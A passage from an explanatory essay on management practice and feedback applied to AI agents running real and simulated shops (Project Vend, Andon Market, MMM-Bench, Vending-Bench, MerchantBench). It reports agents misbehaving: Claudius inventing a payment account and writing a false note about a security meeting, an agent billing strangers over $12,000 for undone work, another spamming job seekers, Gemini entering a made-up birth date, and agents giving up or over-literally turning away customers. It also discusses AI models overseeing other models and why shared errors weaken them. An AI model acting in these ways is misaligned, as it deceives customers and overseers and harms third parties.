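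*Do Management Interventions Last* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the plants that had not received the full program. Many practices had spread to other plants within the same firm, but few to other firms. Two of the most common reasons given for dropping a practice were that a manager had left and that the directors lacked time. Good management practices therefore need someone to keep insisting on them, much like the routines and checklists that managers are supposed to maintain.

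### When feedback makes people worse

Feedback improves performance on average, but it sometimes makes it worse. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, pooled 607 comparisons of people who received feedback with people who did not. Feedback raised performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to about the 66th percentile of the group without feedback. But in over a third of the comparisons, feedback lowered performance, and chance could not explain all of these cases.

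News of success and news of failure had similar effects on average, so the difference was not simply between praise and criticism. In *Feedback Interventions*, a shorter article from 1998, Kluger and DeNisi argue that the result depends on where feedback directs attention. People try to close the gap between their performance and a goal only when they attend to that gap. Feedback that makes them think about themselves uses up attention they need for the task. Feedback that included praise or destructive criticism produced smaller gains than feedback without them.

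A shop manager can work on her next milk order if the area manager tells her that she ordered forty crates, sold thirty-one and has a target of one wasted crate. But she may spend the afternoon worrying about her job if he tells her that he is disappointed in her. Feedback also helped more on simple or familiar tasks, so a new manager with a hard problem may benefit least. Kluger and DeNisi recommend tying feedback to a goal set beforehand and testing whether it works.

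There is less evidence on how often feedback should come. *Meta Analysis of Feedback Frequency and Appraisal Reactions* notes that in earlier studies, the association between feedback frequency and people's reactions to their appraisals ranged from none to large and positive. These studies did not measure how well people worked. Lurie and Swaminathan (2009), in *Is Timely Information Always Better?*, ran four experiments in which people managed an inventory. When demand varied at random, people who received results more often made worse decisions because they paid too much attention to the latest figures.

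The same could happen with milk. Suppose daily sales vary by 20% around their average, independently from day to day, and the average then falls by 5%. A change that small is almost impossible to detect from one day's sales. The average of 16 days still varies by 5%, and it takes 64 days to reduce the variation to 2.5%, half the size of the fall. An empty shelf needs attention the same morning, but a manager who revises her forecasting method every evening will mostly be responding to random variation.

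### Ratings also measure the rater

A chain has to know that a shop manager is doing badly before it replaces her, and many firms rely on ratings for this. *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analyzed ratings of more than 4,000 managers by their bosses, colleagues, subordinates and themselves. The raters' individual tendencies accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in one data set and 53% in the other, while the managers' performance accounted for only 21% and 25%.

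A chain can improve its ratings by averaging several of them. Suppose 21% of the variation in one rating reflects performance, and the other 79% comes from influences that differ independently from rater to rater. With four raters, that second part shrinks to a quarter of its size, so the share that reflects performance becomes

$$\frac{0.21}{0.21 + 0.79/4} \approx 52\%$$

But if a confident manner impresses all four raters, averaging their ratings will not remove that bias. This is a particular concern when language models do the rating.

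### What feedback can change in an agent

A human manager who learns from a mistake remembers the lesson, but the effect of feedback on an agent depends on where the developer or the scaffold puts it. The table's example is the agent that recorded forty crates of milk when the supplier had confirmed thirty. Weights are the model's parameters.

| What the feedback changes | Example | How long it lasts |
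|---|---|---|
| The current context | A message that only thirty crates are coming | Until the session ends or compaction drops it |
| Saved lessons | A note to read the supplier's reply before recording an order | As long as the note survives and the agent reads it |
| The scaffold | Software that rejects an order without the supplier's confirmation | Until a developer changes it |
| The model's weights | Training on many examples of correct ordering | In every copy of the model, until further training changes it |

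Feedback can direct an agent to the wrong thing, even though the agent has no job to worry about. In *FinBalance*, when models learned that their figures disagreed, they mostly made the figures match and overlooked more of the contradictions in the documents.

Saved lessons are the closest equivalent to a manager's teaching, and they reach more workers. Lazear and colleagues estimate that a boss's time is about halfway between a lecture, which helps everyone at once, and private tutoring. A lesson in a shared file is like a lecture because a thousand agents can read it as easily as one, but this also means a false lesson can spread to all of them.

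*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to build up such lessons. The researchers found that an agent that rewrites its whole file of lessons after each task can suddenly lose most of it. In one run, the file had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any lessons.

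In this method, one model attempts a task, a second identifies what went right or wrong from the result, and a third turns this into short, separate entries. Ordinary software then adds the entries to the file, so no single rewrite can erase the existing ones. The method beat strong alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. In *SkillsBench*, by contrast, agents had to write procedures before trying the work, and the procedures made their results worse.

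Agents need reliable feedback to learn useful lessons. Zhang and colleagues' agents could learn without being given correct answers when a program's success or failure showed whether they had done the task properly. Without such a signal, the lessons could make their performance worse. People running a shop have the same difficulty, because they can tell from unsold milk that an order was wrong, but not from a customer's absence why the customer never returned.

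Changing a model's weights requires a score that a developer can train toward. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods reduced the failures significantly while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The agents could check whether a proposal worked because public benchmarks already measured these failures, but few shops have a comparable test of whether their manager keeps her promises.

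### Can a model manage a model?

A scaffold can replace a confused agent in seconds by starting a new session, but the new agent has the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. In its shop experiment, Anthropic gave the shop's agent a manager, a CEO agent named Seymour Cash. Such a manager can notice decline only if it recognizes mistakes that the worker misses.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company tended to agree more, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

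Kim and colleagues also had each model mark other models' answers against its own. Markers overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they counted shared mistakes as correct. They underrated stronger models because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. A manager model that marked work this way would reward subordinates for sharing its mistakes.

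More recent models have not escaped the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two such judges are each wrong in 8% of cases, the earlier formula for two checkers gives

$$0.08^2 + 0.56 \times 0.08 \times 0.92 \approx 4.8\%$$

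for the share of cases where both are wrong. The second judge would therefore catch only two fifths of the first one's errors.

A weaker model might catch more errors. The small open models in the study were right about 66% of the time, but their errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of the leading models. By the same arithmetic, adjusted for unequal accuracy, one of them would catch about 55% of a leading model's errors. But it would also object to about a third of the correct answers, so only one objection in eight would be justified. Whoever had to check the objections would soon start to ignore them.

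Adding more judges does not solve this. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on how one sentence relates to another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

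Copies of a single model are even less independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. People are more independent than models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as the panel of models.

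Some correlation between judges' errors is unavoidable, because every judge finds certain cases hard. But when Kohli, and separately Hossain and colleagues, allowed for difficulty, most of the correlation remained. Wrong reference labels are another possible explanation, since a judge that disagrees with a wrong label is counted as mistaken. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the open models. Wrong labels could matter more for the leading models, because they make so few errors.

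Firms that organize agents into a hierarchy take on this risk. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which a chief investment officer agent oversees 21 agents that each propose a portfolio. It warns that if the agents all run on the same model, apparent diversification could turn into "a single hidden bet", and it recommends mixing models and using ordinary calculation where possible. Discussion among agents might not help. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents can reinforce each other's errors and reach a false consensus.

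Some developers make a reviewing agent stricter by telling it to be skeptical. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, identified 5.4% of weak research proposals with an ordinary prompt and 55.6% with an aggressive one. The aggressive prompt also reduced the share of sound proposals it accepted from 100% to 74.4%. Like a human manager's ratings, the model's verdicts depended heavily on how strict the rater was.

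Setting goals also takes judgment about which work is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this judgment in AI models with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers chose between the proposals, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The test kept only judgments they held with strong confidence. The team estimates that another experienced researcher would agree with the result 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in August, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best model's result was barely distinguishable from guessing.

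A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test measures agreement with researchers, who may also be wrong about which proposals would lead to useful results. A chain can judge a milk waste target much more easily, because it finds out within weeks whether the shop can meet it without running out of milk.

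## What happened when AI agents ran real shops?

Researchers have mostly tested notes, procedures and manager agents one at a time, on tasks that take minutes or hours. Since 2025, Andon Labs, a startup that evaluates AI systems, has put agents in charge of real businesses for months, at first in partnership with Anthropic. These trials are a good source on what goes wrong over a long period. The shops improved after several remedies were introduced together, but nobody ran a matching shop without the remedies, so it is hard to tell which one helped.

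### A month in charge of a fridge

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in spring 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Claudius also had tools for keeping notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

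The shop lost money. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were about 99% of its customers. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, so the feedback apparently had no effect beyond that conversation.

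Claudius's records were also unreliable. On March 31, it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after writing in its notes that Anthropic's security team had met with it and explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, but no such meeting took place. If Claudius had read those notes in a later session, it would have had no reason to doubt them. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered.

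### New tools and compulsory checks

For the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the instructions, and made several additions. The table lists the main additions from Anthropic's second report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025).

| Addition | What it did | Closest human practice |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Kept track of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders | A sales file |
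| Visible purchase costs | Always showed what the shop had paid for each item | Cost prices in the stock book |
| Payment links | Let Claudius collect money before ordering | Payment in advance |
| Reminders | Let Claudius schedule prompts for itself | A diary |
| Price and delivery checks | Made Claudius research both before answering a request | A standard operating procedure |
| Merchandise agent | Took over custom clothing and gifts | A specialist colleague |
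| CEO agent | Set targets and decided on lenient treatment of customers | A manager |

Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, it had to look up both before answering, so prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Anthropic writes that "we rediscovered that bureaucracy matters", and describes procedures as a kind of institutional memory that helps workers avoid common mistakes. The checks also depended on better research tools, much as the hospital checklists came with supplies and training, so the procedure may not account for all of the improvement.

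Showing the purchase cost next to each item is an even simpler remedy. Claudius no longer had to remember a rule against selling at a loss and then search for the cost, though it could still ignore the number.

Anthropic also kept Claudius from paying suppliers. The agent could browse their websites but had to go to a person before each purchase. That person may have stopped some bad orders, in which case part of the shop's improvement came from human judgment.

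### A CEO that approved most requests

The CEO agent, Seymour Cash, gave Claudius targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a shared channel. After the CEO arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away by half.

The CEO was much less strict than those figures suggest. It refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many, or 89% of the total. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. On a $4 snack, a 10% discount gives up 40 cents, while a full refund gives up $4, so a manager who watches only discounts can miss larger losses. Anthropic's figures give the number of these concessions but not their total cost, so the fall in discounts may not have saved any money.

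The CEO was also unreliable with numbers. One of its messages gives a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20, and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which should be $12,350.80. The error is small, but the CEO was supposed to check the shop's finances. Some mornings, Anthropic's staff found that the two agents had been chatting all night, in messages that drifted from sales figures to "eternal transcendence". More forceful instructions eventually stopped this.

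Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite its CEO, Seymour Cash. It explains that Seymour Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and so shared many blind spots, another case of correlated errors. For example, an employee asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law that bans such contracts in the United States. Few human shopkeepers would have known about the law either, so the agents needed a check from someone with different knowledge, which a second copy of the model did not provide.

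The merchandise agent, Clothius, did better. Many of its products made a decent profit, and Anthropic thinks the clear division of roles helped by leaving Claudius to concentrate on food and drinks. This is plausible, but company-branded goods may simply be easier to sell at a profit than snacks, and Andon Labs also bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to profit from the metal cubes that had lost so much money in the first phase.

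### Why did the shop improve?

Unprofitable weeks became rare as the second phase went on, and the business expanded to New York and London. Better models could explain much of this, since Sonnet 4.5 was two versions newer than the model that had failed. The instructions and tools also improved, often at about the same time, and Anthropic admits that the two phases were not clearly separated. Customers who worked at Anthropic had enjoyed talking Claudius into bargains, but they began to tire of it after several months, which would have helped the business even if the agent had learned nothing.

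Anthropic kept adjusting the whole system, which was a sensible way to improve the shops but made it hard to tell which changes helped. With machines in three cities, it could have given a CEO to some and not others and compared their profits.

People also kept stepping in to correct the agents. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, and another employee had to point out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was illegally low. During a vote on the CEO's name, a prankster convinced Claudius that a staff member called Mihir had been elected the actual CEO, and the project's overseers had to restore Seymour Cash as CEO. Customers at an ordinary shop might try to trick an agent less often, but they would also be less likely to help one that had been tricked. Anthropic concludes that its agents still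 needed a great deal of human support.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, was more confident by June 2026. He told Fortune (2026) that the vending business had done so well after six months that it became a bit boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better. But his company builds these systems, and he did not describe a shop run by people to compare it with.

### The handbook Luna lost

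In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a larger shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. As Stan reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock of books, candles and games, set the prices and hours, and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

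Before hiring anyone, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Under its lateness rule, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days meant a formal warning and further ones meant dismissal, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing an article in The Decoder. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but for months it took no action under the employment contract.

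*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that, according to Andon Labs, the handbook had "disappeared from Luna's memory". Luna had been able to find it at some point, since Moneywise reports that Luna updated it after seeing an employee on a smartphone during a quiet period. Andon Labs' staff eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit.

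Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that even then, Luna first recommended a formal warning, and a staff member had to tell it about the warnings it had already given. Luna agreed to dismiss the worker after further prompting. People at Andon Labs, which legally employs everyone in the shop, then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

Luna's records were also too incomplete for its rule to work. According to TechFeed, it logged only six of the 17 late arrivals. If all 17 were evenly spaced over the shop's first four months, there was about one a week, and the third would have triggered a formal warning two weeks after the first. If the six that Luna logged were also evenly spaced, they were about 20 days apart, so no three fell within 30 days. Even a manager who remembered the handbook perfectly could have concluded from that log that the employee had never broken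 the rule.

An ordinary time clock and a few lines of software would have solved both problems by counting late arrivals and sending Luna the relevant rule after the third. Deciding what to do would still have taken judgment, and Luna's was uneven here too. Barmann reports that, to replace the worker, Luna quickly recommended a candidate who may have been underqualified and had missed the first scheduled interview.

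In this incident, people played a larger role than Andon Labs' description of the shop suggests. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, the company's staff intervene only when Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision. Here they intervened because Luna had failed to make a decision. Petersson told reporters that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. An area manager in a grocery chain might have given a shop manager a similar reminder, so needing one does not make Luna useless, but it does mean that the shop had a human manager above its AI one.

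Most of the details come from Andon Labs, which benefits from the publicity. Barmann calls the shop a stunt and suspects that the company led Luna to its decision. However, Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* reports that a worker confirmed the firing to reporters who visited. Andon Labs described the dismissal as "a single event" in a post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model responsible, but TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. By mid-August, the shop had made sales but no profit.

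### Ordering the same things again

Andon Labs also rented a café in Stockholm and gave an agent named Mona full authority to run it (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, 2026). Mona repeatedly ordered far more supplies than the café could use. Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, because Mona could not take earlier orders into account once they had dropped out of it.

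This kind of forgetting can quickly lead to duplicate orders. Suppose the café runs low on napkins, deliveries take three days, and the agent checks the stock each morning. If it sees the low stock but not the pending orders, it will order napkins three times before the first delivery arrives. A larger context window would only postpone the problem. A more dependable fix is to show outstanding orders next to the stock count whenever the agent is about to buy something, as Anthropic did with purchase costs.

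A human manager would have another safeguard, because she would see the boxes herself. Mona depended on what its tools and the café's staff reported. Luna may have had the same weakness, since Barmann's site, SFist, reported in April that Luna couldn't stop ordering candles.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs has since built Pion, a platform where agents can run whole companies. In late 2026 it used Pion to compare three leading models in a test called Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench). Each model started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and a browser, and that the models could create more agents to help. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required delivery within 24 hours.

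All fifteen businesses lost money. The table combines Faisal's account with the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

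GPT-6.2 Astra won by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, says that Andon Labs attributed this strategy more to pessimism than to data. An owner who wanted to build a business would probably prefer Claude Fable 5.2, which did find customers, although one of its five businesses accounted for half of its losses. Losses varied so much between businesses run by the same model that five businesses per model are too few to rank the models with confidence.

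Fable spent about $1,710 altogether, and its revenue covered only about two fifths of that. Just 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At the human rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly as much as it spent. But these figures leave out the cost of running the models, which can be large. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a separate 72-hour test, agents spent about $2,800 on computing and $360 on real-world transactions.

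Rules and permissions probably mattered too. Bottleneck Labs gave each of its seven agents $300 and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and another sent mass emails to job seekers. The researchers voided the invoices and disabled the accounts. MMM-Bench banned its agents from unsolicited outreach, but its models and tools also differed, so we can't tell from these two tests how much the ban achieved.

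The models in MMM-Bench also differed in how much they would do on their own. Faisal says that the rules allowed no human help, yet Astra asked for it 21 times and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks that the other two tried to pass to a human, but to do so it twice entered a made-up date of birth. Fable refused to enter a false one. Independence is therefore a poor measure of an agent's competence, since the agent may complete steps alone that it should have escalated.

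MMM-Bench mostly tested whether agents could start a business, which is a different skill from keeping one in order. The results look poor next to those from simulations such as Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where the earlier GPT-6 Astra ended a simulated year with about $15,500. But MMM-Bench's 77 hours were too short for the kind of failure that occurred at Andon Market, where Luna lost its handbook during months of operation.

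## Do memory tools and scaffolds keep agents coherent for longer?

Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the models, tools and rules in their shops at about the same time, so it is hard to say which change helped. In a simulation, researchers can run the same business many times and change one thing. Some have changed only the model. Changing only the scaffold, as others have done, is the better test of notes, procedures and planning tools.

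### How agents lost a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day for the location. It looked for suppliers with a search engine, ordered by email, and told a second agent to fill the machine, set the prices and collect the cash. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. No single step was difficult. A person who played for five hours without preparation finished with $844 in cash and stock.

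The model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. To make up for this, the scaffold gave it a scratchpad for notes, a store for looking up facts by name, and a store it could search by meaning. None had a size limit.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Every model had runs that collapsed, usually after the same mistake. The supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to stock the machine. When the goods came later in the day, as they often did, the second agent reported an error. The agents treated this error as a crisis, whereas a shop manager would look again in the afternoon. In Sonnet's worst run, the agent declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

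Memory tools could not easily prevent this, because the agents remembered the delivery date but misread what it meant, much like the agent that recorded forty crates of milk. An agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up for more than 800 messages and recovered only when it reread an email and noticed when the supplier had sent it. Agents also made poor use of their notes. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read one back, although writing them may have helped it think.

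### Was a full context to blame?

Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history. The agents that saw more history did worse, and all of them used the memory tools about equally often. But each history length had only five runs, and just two of the five with 30,000 tokens ended with more than they started with, so a single lucky run could have changed the order.

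Across nine models, the correlation between the day a model stopped selling and the day its context filled up was 0.17. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.75, so this result is little evidence either way.

The timing of the failures is more informative. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, which was 24 days before its context was full, so the loss of old messages can't explain its failure. Sonnet stopped on day 102, which was 51 days after its context filled. Backlund and Petersson take such delays as evidence that long inputs alone did not cause the failures, since the input had stopped growing weeks earlier. But seven of the nine models stopped selling only after their context was full, when the scaffold was continually discarding old messages, so lost information may still have contributed to those failures.

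Since every agent had the memory tools, the experiment shows that the tools were not enough, but not whether they helped.

### Better models with the same tools

Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' successor to Vending-Bench, lasts a simulated year. It adds suppliers who try to cheat, late deliveries, customers who demand refunds, and better tools for notes and reminders. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 had $11,182, Claude Opus 4.7 had $10,937 and GPT-5.6 Sol had $9,619. The older GPT-5.5 had $7,524, about half as much as GPT-6 Astra.

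In Vending-Bench 2, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year. In the original test, the leading models used their tools much less after about 120 days, partly because some runs had already ended. The contrast between the two tests reflects better tools as well as better models. But every model in Vending-Bench 2 runs the same business, so the large differences between their results come mainly from the models.

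These differences reflect more than coherence. According to Andon Labs, the best models are also good at negotiating and finding cheap suppliers. A forgetful agent that bargains well could end the year with more money than a careful one that overpays.

### One online shop, two scaffolds

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) varied both the scaffold and the model. Each agent ran a simulated online shop for 365 days, starting with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit. It could offer up to 50 products at once, chosen from 98,843 real products on a Chinese wholesale site.

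The shop held no stock. When a customer ordered something, the shop paid the supplier immediately but received the customer's money only after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews could also arrive days later, so the agent had to connect them with its earlier decisions. The scaffold called the agent every twelve simulated hours, giving it 730 chances to act during the year.

Eight models ran the shop three times on each of two scaffolds, for 48 runs in total. The plain scaffold, ReAct, is little more than the basic agent loop, but it does give the agent some memory in the form of a document it can save and reread. When the agent's history reaches 160,000 tokens, the scaffold reminds it to save what is important, then cuts the history to the latest 30,000.

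The richer scaffold, Hermes, adds planning tools, a memory that the agent sees at every turn, and a search of past sessions. It also lets agents run programs and write and revise their own skills. The table gives average final assets and the agents' activity in their least active 30 days. Activity is the share of chances to act in which agents used at least one shop tool.

| Who ran the shop | Assets, plain scaffold (yuan) | Assets, richer scaffold (yuan) | Change | Lowest activity, plain | Lowest activity, richer |
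|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40,890 | 52,930 | +29% | 99% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31,890 | 35,560 | +12% | 45% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25,730 | 42,320 | +64% | 53% | 63% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24,990 | 23,960 | −4% | 11% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20,740 | 29,420 | +42% | 52% | 19% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20,660 | 59,460 | +188% | 11% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14,470 | 24,690 | +71% | 41% | 62% |
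| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,560 | 16,710 | +155% | 31% | 33% |
| *Three people* | 217,610 | | | 100% | |
| *Rule-based program* | 24,480 | | | 100% | |

Averaged over the eight models, final assets were 53.3% higher on the richer scaffold. The improvement is probably real, because seven of the eight models did better. If the scaffold made no difference, at least seven would improve only about 3.5% of the time. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Qwen3.7-Max accounts for almost two fifths of the total gain and its three runs on the richer scaffold varied widely. Without that model, the average gain is 36%.

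Even the best combination, Qwen3.7-Max on the richer scaffold, reached only 27.3% of the human average. The three people, who had never run an online shop before, sold far more than the agents and adapted better to the seasons. Their average product was in greater demand than 56% of the catalog in June, and than over 80% in December and January. Caution does not explain their success, since 12.5% of their orders ran into problems, well within the agents' range of 9% to 19%, and they paid more in fines than any agent.

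The rule-based program beat four of the eight models on the plain scaffold and two on the richer one. It followed the same daily routine throughout the run, which required no judgment. Each day, it removed products that had not sold for a week or whose supplier had a problem, and replaced them with products that matched keywords in the daily market report.

### What did the richer scaffold change?

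The richer scaffold did not make the agents work more steadily. Activity in the least active 30 days averaged 43% on the plain scaffold and 39% on the richer one. It rose for five models and fell for three, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which still earned more on the richer scaffold. Persistence alone was evidently not enough to match the people's results. On the plain scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as active as the people and made 7,257 tool calls to their 8,311, but it ended with less than a fifth of their assets.

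Agents on the richer scaffold offered more products, an average of 44 compared with 35. Each product in this simulation attracts its own customers, so the larger selection probably explains some of the extra sales.

It is harder to say which feature led the agents to keep their shops full. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus never ran a program of their own but gained 64% and 42%, so programming can't explain their improvement. Skills don't explain the pattern either, since Kimi K2.6 wrote one in each of its three runs and was the only model that did not improve. Hermes also comes with long instructions to keep working until the job is done, and these may have helped as much as the memory.

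### How the shops declined

Shi and colleagues examined the agents' records and found that many gradually stopped managing their shops. On the plain scaffold, Qwen3.7-Max used 68% of its chances to act in the first quarter of the year but only 23% in the last. On the richer scaffold, the share fell from 62% to 37%. Its work also narrowed. On the plain scaffold, checks for supplier problems rose from 14% to 34% of its tool calls, and it did little to find new products or adjust prices.

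Some agents gave up. In one run on the richer scaffold, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop could not recover. It took no action at 355 of its remaining 523 chances, although it could still have done plenty.

Memory sometimes made a mistake last longer. In another run on the richer scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. This was false because the products did not compete for customers. The agent kept acting on the belief, and the shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Claude Opus 4.8 kept careful notes in its runs, dating its hypotheses and marking them as validated or rejected. But the same model formed and judged the hypotheses, so the notes had no independent check.

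Qwen3.7-Max made a simpler error. On day 282 it misremembered the end of the year as day 285 and stopped filling empty places in the shop, although 83 days remained. It noticed only when the simulation continued past day 285. A scaffold could prevent this error by showing the final date next to the current one, as Anthropic did with purchase costs. Claude's mistake would be harder to prevent this way, because nobody could have listed every false theory in advance. Claude needed to remove a few products and see whether sales of the others rose.

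### A scratchpad that never helped

Khanal and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion about memory. They ran their ten open models on their 396 tasks with and without a scratchpad, for a total of 23,392 attempts. With the scratchpad, an agent could save a note at any time and saw all its notes at every later step. None of the ten models scored higher with the scratchpad on tasks that would take a person more than half an hour.

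Khanal and colleagues count six models as hurt by the scratchpad and four as unaffected, but their labels are inconsistent. A drop of 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, is "neutral" for DeepSeek V3 but counts as harm for GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.3 70B. If a drop of 0.03 is neutral for every model, only four were hurt: Kimi K2.5 (−0.14), Mistral Small 3.2 (−0.13), Qwen3 30B (−0.08) and Mistral Nemo (−0.06). They do not give margins of error for these differences, so the smallest could be chance. Still, if the scratchpad had a real benefit, it would be surprising for none of the ten models to improve.

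The design of the test helps explain the result. The agents kept their conversation history with or without the scratchpad, so their notes mostly repeated what they could already see. Saving a note also used one of a limited number of steps (the paper gives the limit as 50 in one place and 70 in another). The notes were part of the input at every later step, and the scaffold allowed only 120,000 tokens of input per attempt.

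Tasks of a few hours are a poor test of memory over months. Every attempt began with a fresh copy of the files, and nothing carried over from one task to the next. Some document tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, while even the least active models in *MerchantBench* averaged 660 calls over the year. The study is therefore good evidence against adding a scratchpad when an agent can already see everything it needs, but it provides little evidence about an agent whose scaffold discards last month's history.

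More selective memory can also help on fairly short tasks, as it did in Wu and colleagues' tests of reminders, though a stronger model supplied those reminders.

### Changing plans once a day
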